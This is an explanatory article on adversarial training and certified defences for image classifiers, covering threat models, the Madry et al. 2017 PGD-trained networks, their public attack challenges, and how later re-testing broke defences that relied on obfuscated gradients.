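# Adversarial training as the empirical baseline for robustness, and how certified defences compare with it

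## Two ways to measure robustness: attack and proof

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on pictures that an algorithm has altered to push it towards a wrong answer. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT published the version that became standard, and researchers have measured other defences against it ever since. The main rival is the certified defence, which supplies a mathematical proof, picture by picture, that no alteration up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer. Results for adversarial training normally come from attacking the finished network, while results for certified defences come from proofs about it. For the same network, pictures and limit on alterations, accuracy under attack is never lower than proved accuracy, so any comparison between the two defences has to account for how each figure was obtained.

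Both approaches respond to a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for small changes to a picture that would maximise a network's prediction error, and found some that a person could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the picture. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

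Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker searches for the fault on purpose, so a measure of robustness has to describe the worst case.

### What the attacker may do

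A worst-case measure of robustness must limit the attacker, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture would always win. The threat model sets these limits by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on image classifiers, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, since a defender cannot count on keeping the design secret. The attacker can change the picture, but the size of the change, measured by a norm, cannot exceed a radius ε (epsilon).

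Two norms dominate. For a change δ made up of one number δᵢ for each value in the picture, they are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each value by up to eight brightness levels. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. A colour picture has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 values,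 and the attacker may change all of them at once.

Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the attacker's changes combined. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by half its full range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. Mathematicians call the set of pictures within the radius a ball under either norm, although with only two values per picture the L2 ball would be a disc and the L-infinity ball a square.

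Researchers pick the radius so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. The ball is a narrow model of an attacker, who in practice might rotate the picture or change its colours. Carlini and colleagues concede that this model fits real threats badly, but defend it as a well-defined test that a network ought to pass first, because a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. The threat model also determines what counts as a successful attack. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that ball may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

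### The inequality

A classifier's loss on a picture is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. For a network f, a picture x and its label y, the worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in the ball:

$$L^{*}(x,y) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Nobody can find this maximum by trying every picture. Even if brightness is limited to whole levels, a radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or about 10^3,780 pictures. So researchers estimate the maximum from below or from above.

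An attack gives the estimate from below. It computes the loss at particular altered pictures and keeps the highest value it meets. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Every picture it tries belongs to the ball, so its result can never exceed the true maximum. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, gives the estimate from above. It computes a region certain to contain every output the network can produce on the ball, usually a region larger and simpler than the real one, and bounds the loss over all of it. The result can never fall below the true maximum. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation in one line:

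$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L^{*} \;\le\; L_{\text{verifier}}.$$

The two families of training differ in the same way. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst case, so the true worst case may be much higher even when that bound is low. Certified training in its original form minimises an upper bound, which limits how bad the worst case can be. Melis and colleagues note that certified training often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

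To get from losses to percentages, take the crudest possible loss, 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. For a single picture, the attack's value is 1 if the attack found a misclassified input in the ball. The true worst-case value is 1 if such an input exists at all, and the verifier's value is 1 unless the verifier proved that none exists. Averaging over a test set turns these values into error rates in the same order. Subtracting each error rate from 1 gives accuracies and reverses the order:

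$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that the classification stays the same for every picture in the ball around the original. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it classifies correctly, is at least as high as either of the other two, because the ball includes the unaltered picture.

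Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly. An attack causes it to misclassify 30 of those 80, and a verifier proves 35 of the remaining 50 safe. The network's true robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%, because the other 15 pictures are undecided. Now suppose a second network has a certified accuracy of 40%. Either network could be the more robust, because the second's robust accuracy is at least 40% and the first's is at most 50%. These figures would show that the second was more robust only if its certified accuracy were above 50%.

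### Why pictures stay undecided

An undecided picture may have an adversarial example that the attack missed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, within an L-infinity radius of 0.1, and the network still classified the picture as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a picture that the network classified as a two.

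The other possibility is that the picture is safe but the verifier's bound was too loose to prove it. Bounds become loose when a method ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but bounding the two terms separately gives a range from −2 to 2. This slack can add up over many layers. Gowal and colleagues measured its effect on a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Simple interval bounds certified 44.12% of the test pictures, and a much slower solver certified 50.02% for the same network.

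Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured both errors at once. They worked with small networks for MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and for some of these networks their verifier found either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for each of the 10,000 test pictures. The table gives their results for four networks of the same design, each with certified training, in L-infinity balls of increasing radius. The column of earlier proofs gives the best previous verifier results for the same networks.

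| Radius | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Certified by earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At 0.1 the attack missed 27 pictures in 10,000. At 0.4 it missed nearly a thousand, and the earlier proofs fell short by more than 1,300. In all four rows the attack came closer than the proofs to the exact answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that reports only attack results, on the grounds that they are typically much tighter than certified figures. These MNIST networks are small, though, and no exact answer is available for the large networks at the top of such leaderboards.

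### Kinds of proof

Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or an adversarial example for every picture. An incomplete verifier is usually faster, but when it finds no proof, the picture may be safe or unsafe. Exact verification is NP-complete, and in practice the known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Researchers therefore limit the time spent on each picture. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes, and Gowal and colleagues allowed 10 for their main solver. When time runs out, a complete verifier also leaves the picture's safety undecided, so certified accuracy depends on the computing budget as well as the network.

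Verifiers can also be combined, because one valid proof is enough to certify a picture. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) tested an MNIST network whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A slow verifier certified only 22% of the pictures by itself, partly because it failed to finish on some of them. Running a fast verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining pictures, raised the figure to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The undecided share fell from 26 percentage points to 12 with no change to the network. Combining attacks lowers the measured robustness instead, because one successful attack is enough to show that a picture is not robust. For this reason AutoAttack, the usual test for adversarially trained networks, runs four attacks in turn. For a given network, the empirical figure can therefore only fall as attacks improve, while the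 certified figure can only rise as verifiers improve.

Certificates also differ in certainty. A deterministic certificate rules out every adversarial example in the ball, while a probabilistic one has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance, for instance at 0.1%. This chance of error comes from random sampling in the certification procedure. The best-known probabilistic method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture.

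*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) compares what it takes to refute each kind of claim. One adversarial example inside the certified ball refutes a deterministic certificate. A claim of 50% empirical robust accuracy already allows for failures on half the images, so refuting it requires an attack that succeeds on more images than the original attack did.

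Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of pictures with a proof, the reverse of the usual meaning. Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the true value, whereas many later papers use it for the result of an attack. Attack success rate can also mislead, because it is often calculated only over the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack. In the example of 100 pictures, it would be 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, while robust accuracy would be 50%.

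### The usual settings

Different groups of researchers use different datasets, norms and radii. Researchers in certified training usually use the settings in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that re-ran the main methods under common conditions. Those in adversarial training usually use RobustBench's settings. A third group builds Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how much the output can change when the input changes, and mostly uses the L2 norm.

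| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Who mainly reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.1 and 0.3 | Certified training |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 2/255 | Certified training |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | Adversarial training and certified training |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels) | L-infinity | 1/255 | Certified training |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | L-infinity | 4/255 | Adversarial training |
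| ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | L-infinity | 1/255 | Early certified training |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | Adversarial training |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 36/255 (about 0.14) | Lipschitz networks |
| ImageNet | L2 | A range of radii | Randomised smoothing |

Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) chose the L2 radius of 36/255 in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* to give the L2 ball roughly the same volume as the L-infinity ball of radius 2/255. Their rule multiplies the L-infinity radius by the square root of d/π, where d is the number of values in the picture. This gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. Using all 3,072 colour values would give about 63/255, so the volumes match less closely than the rule implies.

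Figures from different rows are not directly comparable. A change of radius alone can outweigh the difference between two defences. Using the same method on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues certified 50.02% of pictures at 2/255 and 32.04% at 8/255. However, for a single network and norm, a certificate at 8/255 also covers 2/255, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy at 2/255. A certificate at 2/255 does not cover the rest of the larger ball.

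## The Madry networks of 2017

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, June 2017) describes training one network for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10 on images altered by PGD. Earlier adversarial training had mostly used a weaker, single-step attack, and the resulting networks resisted single-step attacks but failed against attacks that took several steps.

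### Training on one-step examples

Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples by solving an optimisation problem for each picture, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture has one number for each value in the picture, and this number tells how fast the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every value by the full radius in the harmful direction:

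$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single weighted sum, FGSM finds the exact worst case. If the sum has n terms with weights of average size m, an attack of radius ε shifts it by εmn, so tiny changes to many values can add up to a large change in the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model of this kind to tell handwritten threes from sevens, with an error rate of 1.6%. Under FGSM with a radius of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

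They then trained a deeper MNIST network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss at FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the weights changed. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the benefit came from perturbing inputs in the direction that raises the loss.

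Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet. They used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Under this attack, at a radius of 8/255, an ordinary network had 27.2% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 74.5%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. But when they replaced the single large step with ten steps of one brightness level each, the trained network's accuracy was 3.0%, only slightly above the ordinary network's 1.8%. They also tried training on the multi-step examples, found no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

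Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on plain FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean pictures correctly and 88.7% of attacked ones, although a working attack should lower accuracy. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and they believed that the network had learned to recognise the change and infer the label from it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, a 2017 paper, reports the same effect for attacks that never use the true label, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

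Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general explanation. A network can reach a low loss on one-step examples by becoming robust, or by bending its loss so sharply near each picture that the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful changes. In the second case the attack becomes weak and the network stays vulnerable. They checked this on Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network by comparing the directions of one-step and multi-step changes. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. Its gradients were also longer on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished.

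One-step changes computed on the trained network caused errors on 26.6% of pictures, while changes computed on an undefended network caused errors on 36.3% when applied to the trained one. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it. When the better-informed attack does worse, the usual explanation is gradient masking, in which following the gradient does not reliably lead to changes that cause errors.

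Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme form of the same failure on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM examples, but 0.0% of examples made with seven steps of PGD. Later papers call the sudden onset of this failure during training catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues noted that at smaller radii the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

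### The min-max problem

Instead of starting from a particular attack, Mądry and colleagues started from the property they wanted a network to have. If θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed changes, the aim is to solve

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss on one picture, and E denotes its average over pictures. Attacking a network means solving the inner problem with the weights fixed, and training a robust network means choosing weights that make the average worst-case loss small. FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, by treating the loss as linear over the whole ball.

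The formula's history in statistics goes back to work by Abraham Wald in 1939. In the conference version of the paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) credit three papers from 2015 with applying it explicitly to adversarial examples. They add that those papers solved the inner problem with weak attacks, mostly single-step ones.

A small ρ would be a guarantee, because the maximum covers every allowed change. But training with an attack minimises only a lower bound on ρ, so the guarantee does not carry over to the trained network. An early version of the abstract describes a guarantee "that would protect against any adversary", while the conference version limits it to "a well-defined class of adversaries".

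### The training loop

PGD improves on FGSM by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. If α is the step size and Π the operation that returns a point to the allowed set, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

For each batch of training pictures, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball around each picture.
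2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture at that point, and keep only the signs.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result. A value more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of its permitted range, and a value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken k steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered picture, with its original label, and update the weights.

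Mądry and colleagues trained only on the altered pictures, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed them with the originals. The attack starts from a new random point each time a picture comes round again, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts within one batch. The main drawback is training time. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training with a k-step attack takes k + 1 times as long as usual. A seven-step attack therefore takes 8 times as long, and a forty-step attack 41 times.

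A toy network with two pixels, a and b, shows the attack at work. Let the score for the wrong class minus the score for the right class be

$$s = a - b + 5\max(0,\,b-0.52) - 0.35.$$

The network is right when s is negative, and the loss rises with s. The middle term is a ReLU, the most common unit in such networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For the picture (0.50, 0.50) and a radius of 0.10, each pixel may range from 0.40 to 0.60. At the original picture, s is −0.35 and the ReLU outputs 0, so s rises with a and falls with b. FGSM therefore raises a and lowers b, moving to (0.60, 0.40), where s is −0.15 and the network is still right.

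PGD with a step size of 0.08 starts from the random point (0.44, 0.55). The ReLU is on there, so s rises by 4 for each unit increase in b instead of falling by 1.

| | Before the step | Signs | After the step | After projection | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (0.44, 0.55) | +, + | (0.52, 0.63) | (0.52, 0.60) | −0.03 |
| Step 2 | (0.52, 0.60) | +, + | (0.60, 0.68) | (0.60, 0.60) | +0.05 |

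After two steps, s is positive and the network is wrong. But from any start with b below 0.52, PGD ends in the same corner as FGSM and doesn't find the adversarial example. Only 40% of random starts lead to it, so ten independent starts would all miss it about 0.6% of the time.

### Why the weight update is legitimate

Step 6 treats the altered picture as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights, and a small update to them may alter which change is worst. So it isn't obvious that lowering the loss at the old worst change also lowers the worst-case loss.

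Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed changes δ. If the loss is differentiable in the weights, its gradient is continuous, and a single change δ\* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y).$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient, computed at the input change that maximises the loss. Roughly speaking, a tiny update to the weights can shift the position of the maximum, but the loss is nearly flat there, so the shift has no first-order effect on the maximum's value. That leaves only the direct effect of the weights on the loss, which standard training software can compute.

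These networks do not meet all of these conditions. A ReLU has a kink where its input is 0, so the loss is not smooth. Mądry and colleagues answer that the kinks form a set of measure zero, which training will practically never hit. A larger problem is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one. They respond by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the theorem no longer covers the rest of the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also states that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved inexactly, and relies instead on the observation that the method works well in practice.

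A further problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. The appendix of the 2017 paper claims that stepping against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a step can raise it, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts. Suppose two changes to a picture are equally bad, and that after shifting two weights by u and v their losses become 1 + 2u + v and 1 − u + v. Stepping against the gradient of the first loss, with u = −0.2 and v = −0.1, lowers that loss to 0.5 but raises the other to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. Decreasing v alone would have reduced both losses.

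So the theorem motivates the update but does not guarantee that it will work, and the better support comes from experiment. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training in both networks. By the end, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks both classified 100% of their training pictures correctly under the PGD attack. The update did reduce the intended loss, as far as PGD could measure it.

### The loss landscape and the first-order conjecture

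Adversarial training works only as well as the attack it uses, so Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD solves the inner problem. A neural network's loss, as a function of the picture, can have many separate peaks, and a search that only climbs could stop at a low one. They ran PGD on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using 100,000 random starts around each of five test pictures per dataset and continuing until the loss levelled off.

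The searches ended at many different points. These were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Yet the final losses for each picture were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. Along a straight line between two of these points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

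From this they conjectured that PGD is close to the strongest possible first-order attack. A first-order attack uses only the network's loss and the gradient of that loss. If no such attack can reach a much higher loss than PGD, a network that resists PGD should resist all of them. They argued that this class would include every attack then in practical use, since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses gradients. They compared the idea with cryptography, where security means that an attacker with limited computing power cannot succeed.

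The experiment cannot prove the conjecture, and Madry and his colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Random starts are a weak way to look for them in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. Even if PGD reached a high peak from any start within a box spanning 98% of the permitted range of every pixel, that box would fill only 0.98^784 of the ball, or about one part in eight million, and 100,000 random starts would have roughly a 1.3% chance of landing in it even once.

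The clustering also describes one version of PGD, which tries to maximise cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give a small example in which a different loss works better. Their classifier has one input and three classes, and the attacker can succeed only by moving the input left, towards one particular wrong class. PGD moves towards whichever wrong class is closest to winning, and from half of the starting points it moves right and gets stuck. With two starts it succeeds 75% of the time. Their MultiTargeted attack runs PGD against each wrong class separately and always succeeds in this example. They reported that the usual PGD settings, with signed steps of a fixed size on cross-entropy, were sub-optimal for every network and dataset they had tested over the previous year.

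The MNIST network was a counterexample to any broad reading of the conjecture. Mądry and colleagues had trained it against L-infinity changes but also attacked it with L2 changes, and PGD found few adversarial examples even at an L2 radius of 4.5. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) first presented this as a sign of considerable robustness. Mądry and colleagues withdrew that reading in a later revision, after a gradient-free attack showed that the network was far more fragile under L2 changes. They suspected that the network's first layer was masking the gradient. The evidence has held up much better for L-infinity changes, the threat model the network was trained for.

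### Larger networks

A robust classifier has a harder task than an ordinary one because it must correctly classify every point in a ball around each picture. The boundary between classes therefore has to bend around the balls instead of just passing between the pictures. Mądry and colleagues expected this to require more capacity (a larger network), and they tested this expectation by varying the network's size.

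On MNIST, Madry et al. started with a network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but after PGD training at a radius of 0.3 they gave every picture the same label. An attack can't change a constant answer, and these networks seem to have been too small to do better against a strong attack. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell.

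For CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The last column gives the final loss on the examples used for training.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
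| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" concludes that capacity is crucial for robustness, but its CIFAR-10 figures support a narrower claim. With PGD training, the wide network's training loss was about a fiftieth of the simple network's. Its accuracy on test images was 8 percentage points higher without an attack, but only 2 points higher under PGD. Most of the extra capacity went into fitting the training images. Under attack, the wide network classified all of the training images correctly but fewer than half of the test images, so its remaining weakness on CIFAR-10 was a failure to generalise.

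Kurakin and colleagues had also found on ImageNet that larger networks gained more from adversarial training. But size did not make up for their weak, one-step training attack, and even the largest networks remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

### Recipes and results

The final MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. Its training attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, Madry et al. used the wide residual network and a training attack of 7 steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. They then attacked both networks with full knowledge of the weights.

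| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD with more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on a margin loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

The margin loss in the last row is the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the right class. For comparison, an ordinary MNIST network of the same design was 99.2% accurate on clean images and 6.4% accurate under FGSM.

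Since these are all upper bounds, the lowest figure for each network is the most informative. More steps and restarts lowered the MNIST figure from 93.2% to 89.3%, so the training attack had missed adversarial examples for about 4 in every 100 test images. On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. stopped at 20 steps because other settings made no significant difference.

The MNIST result is partly due to the dataset. Nearly every pixel in a handwritten digit is close to 0 or 1, so after a change of at most 0.3 a dark pixel is still below 0.5 and a bright one above it, and rounding would undo the attack. The trained network learned something similar. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight, and these worked as thresholds that ignored small changes to dark pixels. Tramèr and colleagues argued that simple rounding gives similar robustness on MNIST without adversarial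 training. But when Mądry and colleagues built the learned features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test picture. Photographs have no such shortcut, so the 45.8% on CIFAR-10 is the better guide to what the method could do in 2017.

### The public challenges

In the summer of 2017 the group invited other researchers to attack both networks. They published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret, so attackers had to compute their changes on a substitute network and hope the same changes would fool the originals. They also published a cryptographic hash of each weights file, so that any later change to the weights could be detected. Each entry was a set of 10,000 altered test images, and a script checked that every image lay within the radius.

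The secret MNIST network withstood this well. According to *mnist challenge* (2017), the best entry left it with 92.76% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 nobody beat the organisers' starting entry, which left the network with 63.39% accuracy according to *cifar10 challenge* (2017). Both accuracies are far higher than those under attacks with full access to the weights, and neither is much evidence of worst-case accuracy.

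The organisers released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and opened new leaderboards for attacks with full access to the networks. Their starting entry for MNIST, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. Over the next four years, new attacks lowered this to 88.00%, or 162 fewer correct images in 10,000. MultiTargeted reached 88.36%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 88.25%. Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD would have reached 88.21% with better settings, which means that much of the gap between the starting entry and later attacks came from poor tuning.

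On CIFAR-10, the released network had 47.04% accuracy under the 20-step attack, slightly above the 45.8% in the paper, probably because the two figures come from separate training runs. Running the attack with ten restarts lowered accuracy to 45.21%. By August 2018 another attack had lowered it to 44.71%, and in 2019 MultiTargeted lowered it to 44.03%. RobustBench now lists the network at 44.04% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

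Several years of stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of the released CIFAR-10 network by about 3 points and that of the MNIST network by less than 2. These results show that PGD had come close to the best anyone could do against these two networks under L-infinity changes, though they don't prove the first-order conjecture. With FGSM training, by contrast, a few extra attack steps lowered accuracy from 95.1% to zero.

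### How the paper became a baseline

Madry and colleagues called their accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory". The result became the standard of comparison largely because other people could check it. The threat model specified a norm, a radius and an attacker who knew the whole network, so critics could tell which attacks counted against the claim.

Earlier evaluations had often lacked such checks. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.7, tested only with FGSM. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell the digits apart, so the 70% accuracy could only have resulted from the weakness of the attack.

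Releasing the weights removed a second source of doubt. Researchers who retrain someone else's defence and then break it may have made a mistake in the training, but everyone who attacked the released 2017 networks used the same weights. Researchers could rank new attacks on these networks and compare new defences with an accuracy under attack that many independent groups had already tried to lower. The open invitation encouraged those groups to try, and the leaderboards publicly recorded the most successful attacks.

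## How adversarial training survived re-testing

Few other defences of the time held up as well as the 2017 networks. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers for 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. One of them was the paper by Mądry and colleagues. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested all nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), using the norm and radius specified in each paper. Their attacks defeated six of the defences completely and a seventh in part.

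Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, which did not contradict the published claim. The other defence that survived re-testing was also a form of adversarial training, the cascade method, which reuses adversarial examples made on an earlier network. Its claim held up largely because the published accuracy was so low, at 16% for a radius of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues put PGD training above 70% at that radius.

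### How a defence hides its gradients

The seven defences that failed all made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues called this obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the design of the defence.

A one-pixel network shows how rounding the input can stop PGD from finding an adversarial example. Suppose the network rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying it, and let the score for the wrong class minus the score for the right class be s = 4r − 2.3, where r is the rounded value. For a pixel of 0.52, r is 0.5 and s is −0.3, so the network classifies it correctly. Raising the pixel to 0.60 raises s to 0.1, and the network misclassifies it. But rounding makes s flat around 0.52, so the gradient there is zero and PGD started at the original pixel never moves. A few random guesses would find the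 adversarial example here, but guessing is hopeless when the input has thousands of pixels.

The attacker can fix this by running the real network forwards but computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The slope is then 4, so the attacker knows to raise the pixel. This technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), works whenever someone can find a smooth function that approximates the step that blocks the gradient.

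Randomness also hides gradients. One ImageNet defence resized and padded each picture at random, so the gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. Its designers thought that an attack covering all the random choices was computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over a sample of them was enough to cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third group of defences ran a long computation to clean up the picture before classifying it, and gradients tend to vanish or explode when propagated back through so many steps. PixelDefend, one of these, was reported to have 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced this to 9%.

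Thermometer encoding is the most instructive case because its designers combined it with PGD-style training. It replaces each brightness value with a row of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The combination reportedly had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. The BPDA attack lowered this to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding. The network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

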